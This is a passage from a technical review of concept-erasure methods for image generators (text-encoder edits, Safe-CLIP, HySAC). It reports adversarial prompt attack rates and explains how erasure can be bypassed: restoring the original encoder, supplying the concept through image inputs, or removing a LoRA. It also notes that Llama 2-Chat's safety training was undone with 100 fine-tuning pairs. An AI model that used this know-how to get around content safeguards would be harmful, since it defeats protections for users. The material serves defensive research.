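Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses a version of CLIP called ViT-L/14 as its text encoder. Stable Diffusion v1.5 also uses it alone, while Stable Diffusion v3.5 and FLUX.1-dev combine it with other encoders. An edited copy can replace the original in any of these models. Whether the concept stays out of the pictures depends on how the new generator responds to the edited encoder's output and on what other inputs it receives.

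### Other versions of Stable Diffusion

Zhang and colleagues used AdvUnlearn to train an encoder to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4, then loaded it into three other models without further training. These were Stable Diffusion v1.5, which is closely related to v1.4, and DreamShaper and Protogen, which are community models fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion. The arrows show the change from each model's own encoder to the edited one.

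| Generator | Attack success | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 100% → 21.1% | 16.7 → 19.3 | 0.311 → 0.290 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 95.7% → 16.2% | 16.9 → 19.3 | 0.311 → 0.289 |
| DreamShaper | 90.1% → 61.3% | 23.0 → 27.4 | 0.312 → 0.295 |
| Protogen | 83.1% → 43.0% | 20.6 → 24.5 | 0.314 → 0.298 |

The edit works as well in v1.5 as in v1.4. The rates are consistent with a test of about 140 prompts, so the lower rate in v1.5 reflects a difference of about seven prompts and could be chance. In the community models, the edit blocks far fewer attacks and raises the FID more. An edit that lets 61 per cent of attacks through offers little protection against a determined user, although Zhang and colleagues still call the encoder effective there.

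The way AdvUnlearn trains the encoder may explain part of this gap. Let $h_1(z)$ be the probability that the generator of v1.4 draws nudity from the conditioning embedding $z$, and $h_2(z)$ the same probability for another generator. With the edited encoder $\tau'$, the other generator's risk for a prompt $p$ is

$$h_2(\tau'(p)) = h_1(\tau'(p)) + \bigl[h_2(\tau'(p)) - h_1(\tau'(p))\bigr].$$

AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder using gradients that pass through the U-Net of Stable Diffusion v1.4, so training lowers the loss on that model. It doesn't control how much the loss changes when the encoder is used with another image generator. That change is probably small for v1.5 and larger for a model fine-tuned on different pictures.

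TEA and HiRM compute their losses on the encoder's output alone, so their training doesn't favour a particular generator. If TEA gave concept prompts and anchor prompts exactly the same distribution of embeddings, any generator would produce nudity equally often for both, though that rate could still be high in a generator that often produces nudity from harmless prompts. Neither Farashah and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report attack rates for DreamShaper or Protogen, so it is unclear whether their edits transfer better than AdvUnlearn's.

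The test also lacks a control for swapping the encoder. If DreamShaper's makers fine-tuned its text encoder too, loading any v1.4 encoder would discard that fine-tuning, and the swap rather than the edit could cause some of the loss in quality. Loading the unedited v1.4 encoder into DreamShaper would separate the two effects.

### A generator fine-tuned with LoRA

Users also customise a generator by adding a LoRA, the same kind of small trainable weight change that MACE uses to remove concepts. Lee and colleagues loaded an encoder edited with HiRM-R into a version of Stable Diffusion v1.5 with a LoRA trained to make pictures more attractive. They removed "dog" in one test and "frog" in another, using prompts such as "An image of beautiful dog".

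In the example pictures, the dog disappears but the park and trees remain, and prompts for a cat or a lake still work. Diff-QuickFix also transfers to this model. Lee and colleagues also combined the same LoRA with U-Nets edited by UCE and MACE. Both edits still suppressed the target, but UCE changed the cat's pose, and MACE removed the cat along with the dog.

These results are example pictures for two objects and one LoRA, with no success rates. The LoRA was also an easy case, because it was trained to produce attractive pictures in general. A LoRA trained on photographs of dogs could teach the U-Net to draw dogs in response to other words, and an edit to the word "dog" would not prevent that.

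### FLUX.1-dev with only one encoder edited

FLUX.1-dev is a harder case because it has two text encoders. CLIP ViT-L/14 provides a single pooled vector that summarises the prompt, and T5-XXL, a much larger encoder, provides one vector per token. The generator uses the pooled vector to adjust the features in every block but gets the details of individual words from T5.

Lee and colleagues replaced only the CLIP encoder in FLUX, leaving T5 and the generator unchanged. They compared the result with four generator edits made directly on FLUX. The table shows the share of pictures in which the detector NudeNet found nudity. Ring-38 is a set of adversarial prompts similar to Ring-16.

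| Method | Part edited | Ring-16 | Ring-38 | MMA | I2P | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited FLUX.1-dev | – | 88.4% | 87.4% | 25.4% | 4.5% | 0.308 |
| Diff-QuickFix | CLIP encoder | 57.9% | 51.6% | 12.2% | 4.4% | 0.306 |
| HiRM-R | CLIP encoder | 37.9% | 39.0% | 9.7% | 3.2% | 0.308 |
| UCE | Generator | 65.3% | 66.3% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 0.309 |
| ESD | Generator | 41.1% | 33.7% | 7.1% | 2.9% | 0.307 |
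| EraseAnything | Generator | 29.5% | 24.2% | 6.6% | 2.6% | 0.305 |
| Concept Ablation | Generator | 11.6% | 11.6% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 0.302 |

Without any training on FLUX, HiRM-R cuts the rate on Ring-16 by more than half, about as much as ESD does with training. But EraseAnything and Concept Ablation do better than HiRM-R on every set of prompts, and Concept Ablation leaves less than a third as many successful attacks on Ring-16. On I2P, HiRM-R lowers the rate by only about a quarter, and Diff-QuickFix has almost no effect.

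Both encoder edits are much weaker here than in Stable Diffusion v1.4, where HiRM-R blocked every Ring-16 prompt and Diff-QuickFix let only 6.3 per cent through. Lee and colleagues conclude that good transfer is a particular strength of HiRM, not of CLIP edits in general. One possible reason is that HiRM-R's loss covers every position in the prompt, including the end marker from which FLUX takes the pooled vector, while Diff-QuickFix is fitted to the last token of the target's name.

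The unedited T5 encoder probably limits the damage to other prompts too, because it still encodes every caption correctly. HiRM-R lowered the CLIP score on COCO captions from 0.315 to 0.304 in Stable Diffusion v1.4, but left it at 0.308 in FLUX. Lee and colleagues add that HiRM-R's images largely keep the layout and background of the originals, while ESD, EraseAnything and Concept Ablation often change both.

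### Why an unedited encoder leaves a path open

A model with two text encoders computes

$$M(p) = G(\tau_1(p), \tau_2(p)).$$

Suppose an edit makes $\tau_1$ produce the same vector for "a nude woman" and "a woman". The generator can still distinguish the prompts if $\tau_2(p)$ differs between them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the generator draws nudity with probability 0.9 when both encoders indicate it, 0.4 when only T5 does, and 0 when neither does. Editing CLIP lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.4, and making CLIP's output more harmless can't lower it further. Only a CLIP vector that counteracts the information from T5 could do that. HiRM-R's random targets might have this effect, but Lee and colleagues don't test it.

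TEA's risk bound leads to the same conclusion. For two encoders, the bound applies to the pair $(\tau_1(p), \tau_2(p))$. If the set of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$ includes those that ignore the first member of the pair, the divergence is at least as large as for T5 alone:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}}(\text{both encoders}) \ge d_{\mathcal{H}}(\text{T5 alone}).$$

If such a classifier can separate the two groups perfectly using the unedited T5 vectors, the term $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}}$ equals 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. TEA trains on every word of a prompt because the generator can pick up the concept from any position left out of training, and with an unedited encoder, every position is left out.

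Editing both encoders is necessary to close this path, but it may not be enough. In Stable Diffusion v3.5, TEA trains a separate discriminator for each of the three encoders, and each discriminator receives only its own encoder's output. Suppose two encoders output one number each. Concept prompts produce the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally often, and anchor prompts produce (0, 1) and (1, 0) equally often. Each number has the same distribution in both groups, but the two numbers match only for concept prompts, so the pair still identifies the concept. Real encoders may not behave this way, but training with separate discriminators doesn't rule it out.

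### FLUX.1-dev with both encoders edited

Farashah and colleagues tested whether editing both of FLUX.1-dev's text encoders closes the gap. They used TEA to edit the three encoders of Stable Diffusion v3.5: CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP encoder and T5-XXL. FLUX.1-dev's encoders have the same architectures as CLIP ViT-L/14 and T5-XXL, so the researchers loaded the edited versions of those two into FLUX.1-dev without training anything on it.

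Encoders edited by TEA reduced the average attack success rate on three sets of adversarial prompts from 66.2 to 24.5 per cent, and those edited by DES reduced it to 31.8 per cent. Most of the difference came from the Ring-A-Bell prompts, where the success rate was 48.1 per cent with TEA and 65.8 per cent with DES. The two methods were nearly equal on MMA, at 12.2 and 13.0 per cent.

TEA lowered the average by more than four fifths in Stable Diffusion v3.5 itself, but by a little under two thirds in FLUX, so the transfer is incomplete even with both encoders edited. Farashah and colleagues report no FID or CLIP score for FLUX. The example pictures suggest that other content survives, but they can't show how well.

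The two papers' rates for FLUX are not comparable, so they do not establish that TEA works better than HiRM there, or that editing T5 as well as CLIP gives it an advantage. As with Stable Diffusion v1.4, the results differ even for the unedited model, which produced nudity for 67.9 per cent of the MMA prompts in Farashah and colleagues' test and for only 25.4 per cent in Lee and colleagues'. Testing TEA's edited CLIP encoder with the original T5, and its edited T5 with the original CLIP, would show how much each edited encoder contributes.

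### Two detectors, two different results

Some of the attacks on FLUX still counted as successful after the TEA edit may have failed. Farashah and colleagues looked at pictures that NudeNet had flagged and found clothed people whose bare shoulders, midriffs and upper chests had triggered the detector. They suggest that FLUX's higher resolution and realistic skin make such false alarms more likely than in Stable Diffusion v1.4.

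Farashah and colleagues then ran the same pictures through LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge whether an image is safe and, if not, which category of unsafe content it shows. They counted only the categories for nudity and sexual content. The LlavaGuard averages in the last row are calculated from their results.

| Prompts | NudeNet, unedited → TEA | LlavaGuard, unedited → TEA |
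|---|---|---|
| MMA | 67.9% → 12.2% | 11.5% → 0.3% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.2% → 48.1% | 46.8% → 16.5% |
| P4D | 58.7% → 13.2% | 20.7% → 0.8% |
| Average | 66.2% → 24.5% | 26.3% → 5.9% |

The detectors disagree about at least 564 of the unedited model's pictures for the 1,000 MMA prompts. After the TEA edit, LlavaGuard detects almost no nudity on MMA and P4D, but still detects it for about one in six Ring-A-Bell prompts. The average relative reduction is also larger when measured with LlavaGuard, at 78 per cent compared with 63 per cent with NudeNet.

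LlavaGuard could also be wrong in the other direction. It classifies images by overall safety, so it might pass a nude painting that NudeNet correctly flags. Farashah and colleagues report no results based on human labels. The true rates after the edit may lie between the two columns. DES was not included in the LlavaGuard test, so it is unknown whether TEA's lead over DES in FLUX depends on the detector.

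Rankings of methods may depend less on the detector than the rates do. Lee and colleagues had a vision-language model score the safety of pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 12 edited or steered versions of it, on a scale from 1 to 5. No version moved more than three places between this ranking and NudeNet's. HiRM-R came first with an average of 4.88, while RECE, which tied with it under NudeNet, came third.

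On FLUX, Lee and colleagues report only NudeNet rates, so HiRM-R's 37.9 per cent on Ring-16 may also include images of clothed people. False alarms could even favour the generator edits in that comparison. If an edit keeps the scene and dresses the person, NudeNet can still flag the visible skin, whereas an edit that changes the whole composition may leave no person in the picture.

### Moving a generator edit

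Some generator edits, such as SPM's modules, can also be moved between models. Each module has two vectors whose lengths must match the sizes of a layer's input and output. A module made for Stable Diffusion v1.4 therefore fits v1.5 and models fine-tuned from it, but not FLUX, whose layers have a different structure. An edited CLIP encoder fits both Stable Diffusion v1.4 and FLUX.

UCE should be more portable than SPM, although this is an inference from its formula and not a published result. Because UCE multiplies every key and value matrix by the same matrix $P$, that $P$ should work for any generator that applies such matrices to the same embeddings, whatever the size of its other layers. Applying it requires one multiplication per matrix and no training. In principle, UCE can be used in any generator that accepts an edited encoder, provided that someone can change the generator's weights.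 Its weakness against adversarial prompts would remain.

Editing the encoder leaves the generator's files unchanged. A company that runs ten fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion can load the same edited encoder for all of them, while with UCE it would have to modify ten U-Nets. SPM is nearly as convenient because its modules are also separate files.

### Encoders in newer generators

Most of the newest open models no longer use the encoders that researchers have edited. FLUX.2, which Black Forest Labs released in November 2025, uses a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model from Mistral as its text encoder, rather than CLIP or T5-XXL. FLUX.2 klein, a smaller version from 2026, uses the language model Qwen3, so even models from one family may not share an encoder. Alibaba's Qwen-Image uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. Alibaba's video model Wan 2.2 uses umT5, a multilingual relative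 of T5 with its own vocabulary and weights.

The CLIP and T5 encoders that AdvUnlearn, HiRM and TEA edited fit none of these models. The argument for reuse still applies because developers continue to use the same encoder in more than one model. Tencent's video model HunyuanVideo 1.5, for example, uses Qwen2.5-VL as its main text encoder, so one edited copy might work in both Qwen-Image and HunyuanVideo 1.5.

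The transfer tests by Zhang, Lee, Farashah and their colleagues cover only CLIP and T5, not a large chat-style language model. Farashah and colleagues have come closest to editing such an encoder, because T5 is also a language model. In 2024, Fuchi and Takagi expected that updating the MLPs would also remove concepts from encoders of this kind, but they lacked access to a suitable image model to test this.

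There is no obvious reason why such an edit should be impossible. HiRM took the idea of random goal vectors from RMU, a method that makes language models lose hazardous knowledge, and TEA needs only the encoder's output vectors. But three of the current methods' assumptions may not hold:

- **Memory.** TEA trains all layers above the word embeddings with an optimiser that stores two extra numbers per weight. For 24 billion weights at 16-bit precision, the weights, their gradients and these extra numbers would take 192 gigabytes. Training a single block as in HiRM, or a LoRA, would need far less.
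- **Choice of layer.** The causal tracing that pointed HiRM and Diff-QuickFix to the first block found no such layer in DeepFloyd's T5 encoder.
- **Layers the generator reads.** FLUX.2 takes its text vectors from three intermediate layers of the language model. TEA reduced the difference between concept and anchor prompts most strongly in CLIP's last layers, and a similar edit might leave more of the concept in the layers that FLUX.2 uses. The loss would have to cover those layers directly.

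Some models have no separate text encoder. In HunyuanImage 3.0, which Tencent released in 2025, one large network both processes the prompt and generates the picture, so the formula $M = G \circ \tau$ no longer describes two parts that can be swapped or frozen separately. Changing the layers that process the prompt also changes the layers that generate the picture. An edit would therefore need new safeguards for image quality, and replacing one file would not transfer it to another model.

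Reuse is therefore most promising among models that share every text encoder, but each combination still needs its own test. SPM's modules can also often be reused within one family of fine-tuned models. An encoder edit has a clear advantage when generators have different architectures but share all their encoders, as long as the edit covers every encoder.

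## Can an edited encoder still be used for search, classification and captioning?

Stable Diffusion's text encoder is one half of CLIP. OpenAI trained it together with an image encoder so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. Let $u(p)$ be CLIP's vector for a text $p$, which comes from the end-of-prompt marker, and $v(x)$ its vector for a picture $x$, both scaled to length 1. The score for how well they match is

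$$s(p,x) = u(p)\cdot v(x).$$

An image search computes this score for the query and every picture in a collection, then returns the highest-scoring ones. Zero-shot classification, which needs no training examples, turns each class name into a text such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the class whose text best matches the picture. Captioning can work without the text encoder. For example, LLaVA, an assistant that describes pictures and answers questions about them, passes the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model.

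An encoder edit made for image generation changes $u$ but not $v$, so it can affect search and classification but has no effect on LLaVA. If the edit gives "a nude woman" the vector of "a woman in a dress", a search for "a nude woman" returns images of women in dresses. Some operators would welcome that, as long as harmless queries still work.

### Edits made for generation

Even a small shift in the text vector can change a search result. If the edit changes $u(p)$ to $u(p)+\delta$, the difference between the scores of two pictures changes by

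$$\delta\cdot\bigl(v(x_1)-v(x_2)\bigr),$$

which is at most $\lVert\delta\rVert\,\lVert v(x_1)-v(x_2)\rVert$. Suppose the old and new vectors of a harmless query have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so that $\lVert\delta\rVert = 0.2$, and the vectors of the two pictures are 0.8 apart. The difference can then change by up to 0.16. This is a lot, because even a matching caption and picture typically score only about 0.3. But the worst case requires $\delta$ to point exactly along the line between the two pictures. For a random direction in CLIP's 768 dimensions, the typical change is about 0.006.

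The training loss determines the directions in which an edit can move the encoder's vectors. TEA and DES both try to keep the vectors of harmless prompts unchanged. AdvUnlearn preserves only the U-Net's predictions, so its loss doesn't penalise a shift that leaves those predictions unchanged but spoils the match with the image encoder. HiRM has no preservation loss.

Zhang, Lee, Farashah and their colleagues compared these edits by evaluating generated images, using attack success rates, FID and CLIP score. These metrics don't test whether the edited text encoder still matches CLIP's image encoder, so it is unclear how well HiRM, TEA, AdvUnlearn and DES preserve search and classification. Anyone could test this without training by pairing the edited text encoder with the original image encoder and running the usual benchmarks.

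### Safe-CLIP: editing both encoders

*Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) edited both CLIP's text encoder and its image encoder so that their outputs would still match. The edits targeted 20 categories of unsafe content, including nudity, violence, hate and drug use.

Each of the 165,000 entries in the ViSU training set pairs a harmless picture $x_i$ and its caption $p_i$, both from COCO, with an unsafe caption $p_i^*$ and picture $x_i^*$ of a similar scene. The unsafe captions came from the language model Llama 2-Chat, fine-tuned on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe sentences, which was enough to undo its safety training. A second round of training favoured captions that another language model classified as unsafe and that stayed close in meaning to the original. A diffusion model trained on explicit material then generated the unsafe pictures. Twenty people checked 1,000 entries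 and judged 89.6 per cent of the generated captions to be unsafe, but only 73.2 per cent of the generated pictures.

The training objective has two parts. Both use a contrastive loss, which pulls matching vectors together and pushes the other combinations in a batch apart. For two lists of $N$ vectors $a_i$ and $b_i$ and a temperature $T$, it is

$$C(a,b) = -\frac1N\sum_{i}\left[\log\frac{e^{a_i\cdot b_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{a_i\cdot b_j/T}}+\log\frac{e^{a_i\cdot b_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{a_j\cdot b_i/T}}\right].$$

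With $u_0$ and $v_0$ for the frozen original encoders, the redirection losses, written here without their weights, are

$$L_{\text{redir}} = -\frac1N\sum_i\bigl[u(p_i^*)\cdot u_0(p_i)+v(x_i^*)\cdot v_0(x_i)\bigr]+C\bigl(u(p^*),v_0(x)\bigr)+C\bigl(v(x^*),u_0(p)\bigr).$$

They move each unsafe caption and picture to the original positions of their harmless counterparts. The preservation losses have the same form but use harmless inputs:

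$$L_{\text{pres}} = -\frac1N\sum_i\bigl[u(p_i)\cdot u_0(p_i)+v(x_i)\cdot v_0(x_i)\bigr]+C\bigl(u(p),v_0(x)\bigr)+C\bigl(v(x),u_0(p)\bigr).$$

The training targets all come from the original encoders, so Stable Diffusion can use the new text encoder, and LLaVA can use the new image encoder, without further training. The method trains a LoRA in each encoder, and each LoRA can then be merged into its encoder's weights.

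| Task | What the figure counts | Original CLIP | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with harmless captions | Correct picture comes first | 36.8% | 45.9% |
| Search with unsafe captions | Harmless counterpart comes first | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Search with unsafe pictures | Harmless caption comes first | 4.5% | 19.1% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, I2P prompts | Unsafe pictures | 35.7% | 22.2% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, ViSU prompts | Unsafe pictures | 26.2% | 3.6% |
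| LLaVA, describing photographs with nudity | Unsafe descriptions | 62.6% | 26.7% |

Safe-CLIP is better than the original CLIP at finding pictures from harmless captions, but the improvement comes from extra training on COCO, which also supplied the test pictures. A version that Poppi and colleagues trained without the redirection losses ranked the correct picture in the first ten for 83.7 per cent of captions, compared with 81.8 per cent for Safe-CLIP and 71.6 per cent for the original.

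Finding the one harmless counterpart of an unsafe caption is a harder test than an operator may need, because any harmless result might do. Poppi and colleagues therefore also mixed real unsafe photographs with 10,000 harmless pictures and searched them using unsafe captions. The share of searches whose top result was an unsafe photograph fell from 57.1 to 8.4 per cent in a collection of nudity, and from 47.8 to 16.7 per cent in one that includes violence and discrimination. When unsafe pictures from the second collection were used to search for captions, the share with an unsafe top result fell only from 41.4 to 34.5 per cent. The image encoder therefore still recognises much unsafe content other than nudity.

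In image generation, the edit works far better on ViSU prompts, which resemble the captions used to train it, than on I2P prompts, which come from real users. It is also weak against adversarial prompts.

In captioning models, the edit lowers performance on tasks unrelated to unsafe content. Poppi and colleagues put an edited image encoder into LLaVA 1.5 and tested it on four standard benchmarks. The perception score on MME, a broad test of visual understanding, fell by 16 per cent. Accuracy fell from 54.8 to 50.4 per cent on questions about diagrams, and from 87.0 to 82.8 per cent on questions about whether an object is in the picture.

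### The cost of redirection

Classification can suffer more. In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) retrained Safe-CLIP and measured its zero-shot accuracy on 11 datasets. It averaged 52.2 per cent, compared with 74.3 per cent for the original CLIP. Training on only the harmless half of ViSU lowered CLIP's average to 67.3 per cent, so about a third of the loss comes from fine-tuning on a narrow set of captions and the rest from redirection.

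Yousaf and colleagues blame the contrastive loss and poorly matched pairs. In ViSU, a caption about a gun on a table next to a child is paired with a harmless caption about a cake on a table next to fruit. If the same batch contains a caption about a child at a table with some food, the loss pushes the gun caption away from that caption, although it would be a better match than the cake caption.

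Their method, SafeR-CLIP, makes three changes. It pairs each unsafe caption with the most similar harmless caption in the whole dataset, $\hat p_i$, and starts training with the pairs that are most alike. It also replaces the other captions in the batch with a single negative example, the unsafe caption itself. For the image encoder, the new loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_i\log\Bigl(1+\exp\bigl(v(x_i^*)\cdot u_0(p_i^*)-v(x_i^*)\cdot u_0(\hat p_i)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

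which is large when an unsafe picture matches its unsafe caption better than the harmless one. SafeR-CLIP raised the average accuracy to 60.2 per cent and produced about as many unsafe pictures in Stable Diffusion as Safe-CLIP (16.0 and 16.1 per cent on I2P). It recovers about a third of the loss, but remains 14 points below the original CLIP.

How much Safe-CLIP loses depends on the test. In *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*, Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (2025) used five datasets, only one of which is among the 11 used by Yousaf and colleagues, and the average result was almost the same for CLIP (59.7 per cent) and Safe-CLIP (59.8). Accuracy fell from 95.6 to 88.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of ten everyday classes, but rose on two datasets where CLIP does badly. The 11 datasets include finer distinctions, such as types of flower and models of car, which redirection may damage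 more. Yousaf and colleagues also retrained Safe-CLIP with a smaller batch and a lower learning rate than the original, so the two papers tested different edits.

*ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) addresses another fault in the training data. ViSU treats every generated caption and picture as unsafe, but a caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office. In the paper's new dataset, only one of the two is unsafe in 39 per cent of the generated pairs. ShieldCLIP therefore labels captions and pictures separately, redirects only the unsafe ones and keeps the safe ones in place.

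Stable Diffusion v1.4 produced unsafe pictures 3.5 per cent of the time on I2P with ShieldCLIP's text encoder, and 21.8 per cent of the time with Safe-CLIP's. The same two detectors labelled the training pictures and judged the results, which may have helped ShieldCLIP. DES, which edits only the text encoder, reached 3.9 per cent, so a low rate of unsafe pictures doesn't require editing the image encoder.

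### Keeping unsafe content recognisable

Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues argue that a model that doesn't represent unsafe content can't distinguish it from safe content. Their alternative, HySAC, keeps both kinds and separates them, so the operator can choose which to retrieve.

HySAC places CLIP's vectors in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the origin. This suits hierarchies, with general concepts near the origin and more specific ones further out. HySAC treats an unsafe scene as a more specific version of its harmless counterpart. For each ViSU entry, it places the harmless caption nearest the origin, followed by the harmless picture, the unsafe caption and the unsafe picture.

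The training loss enforces this order with cones. Each vector $q$ has a cone that opens away from the origin, with the half-angle

$$\omega(q)=\arcsin\!\left(\frac{2K}{\sqrt{k}\,\lVert q\rVert}\right),$$

where $-k$ is the curvature of the space and $K=0.1$. If $\phi$ is the angle at $q$ between the cone's axis and the next item in the order, the loss is $\max(0,\phi-\omega(q))$. It is zero when the item lies inside the cone. Contrastive losses also keep every caption close to its picture, including the unsafe ones.

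To search for safe content, the operator moves the query towards the origin until it is about as far from the origin as safe items typically are. A moderator can instead move it to the region of unsafe items. The table shows how often each model ranked the right picture first when the query was an unsafe caption and the collection contained both safe and unsafe pictures.

| Model | Harmless counterpart first | Matching unsafe picture first |
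|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.0% | 68.4% |
| Safe-CLIP | 8.0% | 47.7% |
| HySAC | 30.5% | 81.1% |

HySAC does best in both searches. Safe-CLIP still ranks the unsafe picture first for almost half of the captions, so it recognises unsafe content less well than before but doesn't reliably hide it.

HySAC can also act as a filter by flagging any picture whose vector lies beyond a certain distance from the origin. Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.5 per cent on photographs with nudity and 78.9 per cent on a mixed set of safe and unsafe pictures, the best of the six filters they compared. The nudity set contains no safe pictures, so a filter that flags everything would score 100 per cent on it. Their test of different thresholds also suggests that the two results come from different settings. At the threshold that gives 99.5 per cent on nudity, the filter wrongly flags 43.7 per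 cent of the safe pictures in the mixed set. At the next higher threshold they tried, false alarms fall to 16.5 per cent, but accuracy on nudity drops to 89.2 per cent.

It remains unclear whether HySAC works for image generation, because Stable Diffusion's U-Net cannot use HySAC's hyperbolic vectors without adaptation. Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues leave that adaptation to future work.

### Removing a class from CLIP

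Some researchers want CLIP itself to stop recognising a class, and they usually test this with zero-shot classification. *ICED* (2026), for example, uses groups of four related ImageNet subgroups. It removes one subgroup, then measures accuracy on that subgroup and on the three it should keep. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) also uses one set of pictures to forget and another to retain.

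Removing a class completely without damaging similar ones is difficult here too. *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* (2025) reports that nearly all the methods tested on a dataset of pets struggled to remove fine-grained classes. The exceptions used gradient ascent (training that increases the error on the target) and clearly lowered accuracy on other fine-grained classes.

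The list of possible answers also affects the result. A classifier that can choose only between "dog" and "bus" may still label a dog correctly after losing most of what distinguishes dogs from cats. In *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025), CLIP labelled most dogs as cats after "dog" was removed, but still recognised some. MERU, a similar model that uses hyperbolic space, recognised none and labelled them mainly as cats and horses. Hyperbolic space alone therefore doesn't preserve unsafe content. HySAC keeps it recognisable because its training losses require that.

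An edit that stops a model from recognising a concept may not stop an image generator from drawing it. DIET, which *Recursive CLIP* (2026) uses to test several CLIP models, removes a class by adding LoRAs to the image encoder. Stable Diffusion doesn't use that encoder to generate images, so it would still draw the class. Conversely, an edit to the text encoder leaves the image encoder's vectors unchanged, so anyone could train a small classifier on them to recognise the removed concept.

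### One encoder or two

A generator is safer if its text encoder does not pass nudity on to it, but a moderation filter that uses the same encoder still has to recognise nudity. One common filter compares a picture's CLIP vector with the vectors of 17 phrases for unsafe concepts. According to Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, Stable Diffusion's own safety checker took this approach.

Suppose such a filter flags any picture that scores above 0.25 for "nude person" (these numbers are invented). A nude photograph scores 0.27 for "nude person" and 0.22 for "person", while a clothed portrait scores 0.19 for "nude person" and 0.26 for "person", so the filter flags only the nude photograph. If an edited text encoder gives "nude person" the vector of "person", the nude photograph's score for "nude person" falls to 0.22 and the portrait's rises to 0.26, so the filter misses the nude photograph and flags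 the portrait.

The filter can avoid this by computing the vectors of its phrases once with the original text encoder and storing them. This is enough after an edit like TEA, which doesn't change the image encoder. With Safe-CLIP, the filter also needs the original image encoder, because Safe-CLIP's image encoder moves the vectors of unsafe pictures towards those of harmless ones.

Captioning has the same conflict. A harmless description of a violent photograph may suit an application for children, but it would mislead a moderator who relies on it to decide whether to remove the photograph.

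Two copies of CLIP's text encoder need little storage, at about 492 megabytes each. An operator can also store only the difference between them as a LoRA, and switch it on for generation and off for moderation. A LoRA of rank 16 on all of the encoder's attention and MLP matrices has about 2.7 million numbers, roughly 2 per cent of the encoder. If the encoder is a large language model with 24 billion weights, however, a second copy at 16-bit precision takes another 48 gigabytes.

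A second copy also makes it easier to undo the edit. According to Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, one advantage of Safe-CLIP over separate filters is that nobody can switch it off by changing a line of code. This advantage disappears if the original encoder or a removable LoRA comes in the same package. The loss matters little to a company that runs the model on its own servers. Even when a company publishes only the edited encoder, users can download the original CLIP elsewhere.

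For image search, a company that edits only the text encoder can keep its stored image vectors, because the image encoder hasn't changed. It can run the public's queries through the edited text encoder and moderators' queries through the original. If it edited the image encoder instead, it would have to compute new vectors for the whole collection, and keep the old ones too if moderators needed them.

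## What can the generator still draw after each kind of edit?

An encoder edit leaves the image generator $G$ unchanged, so $G$ can still draw the removed concept from any input that carries the concept but bypasses the edited encoder $\tau'$.

The simplest way to get around an edit to the text encoder is to put the original encoder back, which restores the original model. A user can also supply the concept through an image instead of the prompt. Some tools accept a reference image or a picture with a gap to fill in, and a generator can finish a partly formed image that another model began.

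The formula $M(p) = G(\tau(p))$ hides these inputs because it leaves out the grid from which denoising starts. With that grid written as $s$, the edited model is

$$M'(p, s) = G(\tau'(p), s).$$

Normally $s$ is pure noise. If it already contains part of a picture, the edit has no influence on what that part shows.

The same gap appears in the risk bound for TEA, where Farashah and colleagues assume that the random noise is independent of the prompt. For a fixed grid $s$, their proof gives

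$$R_c(s) \le R_n(s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}},$$

where $R_n(s)$ is the risk that a concept-free prompt produces the concept from that grid. With pure noise this risk is close to zero. Suppose instead that $s$ is a half-formed church, which the generator completes as a church for 60 per cent of harmless prompts (an invented figure). An edit that makes the two groups of embeddings identical then still leaves a risk of 60 per cent for prompts that ask for a church.

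Most of the common generator edits hold up poorly against such inputs, even though they change the network that draws the image.

### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways in which an edit can keep a concept out of pictures. (They are a different group from the one behind MACE.) Bayes' rule makes the difference clear. For a picture $x$ and a prompt $c$,

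$$P(x \mid c) \propto P(x)\,P(c \mid x),$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability that the generator produces the picture without any prompt, and $P(c \mid x)$ measures how well the picture fits the prompt.

What Lu and colleagues call guidance-based avoidance changes the second factor. The concept's name no longer guides the generator towards the concept, but $P(x)$ stays the same for pictures that show it. Destruction-based removal lowers $P(x)$ for those pictures, so they become unlikely whatever the prompt.

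By these definitions, an encoder edit can only be avoidance, apart from any small shift it causes in the embedding of the empty caption. This follows from the model's structure, as Lu and colleagues tested only generator edits.

Lu and colleagues expected the two kinds of edit to differ in what the model draws instead of the concept. After a destructive edit, the concept's name would still steer the generator towards where the concept was, and it would draw something nearby. After avoidance, the name would give no clear direction and the pictures would vary. To test this, they generated 25 pictures per concept at several strengths of each edit. Gradient ascent and Task Vector, two methods that lower the likelihood of the concept directly, tended to produce one consistent substitute, while ESD produced more varied pictures. In an earlier workshop paper, *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion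 Models?*, the same group called these substitutes "memory sinks" and found that the original model could already draw them.

However, a consistent substitute is weak evidence that the generator has lost the concept, as Lu and colleagues partly acknowledge. HiRM-S should also give consistent pictures, because it trains the encoder to replace the target with one chosen anchor, yet it leaves the generator unchanged.

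### Seven generator edits under test

The tests used Stable Diffusion v1.4 with ten objects, such as a church, a parachute and a golf ball, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. Four of the edits were UCE, RECE and the two versions of ESD. The other three were:

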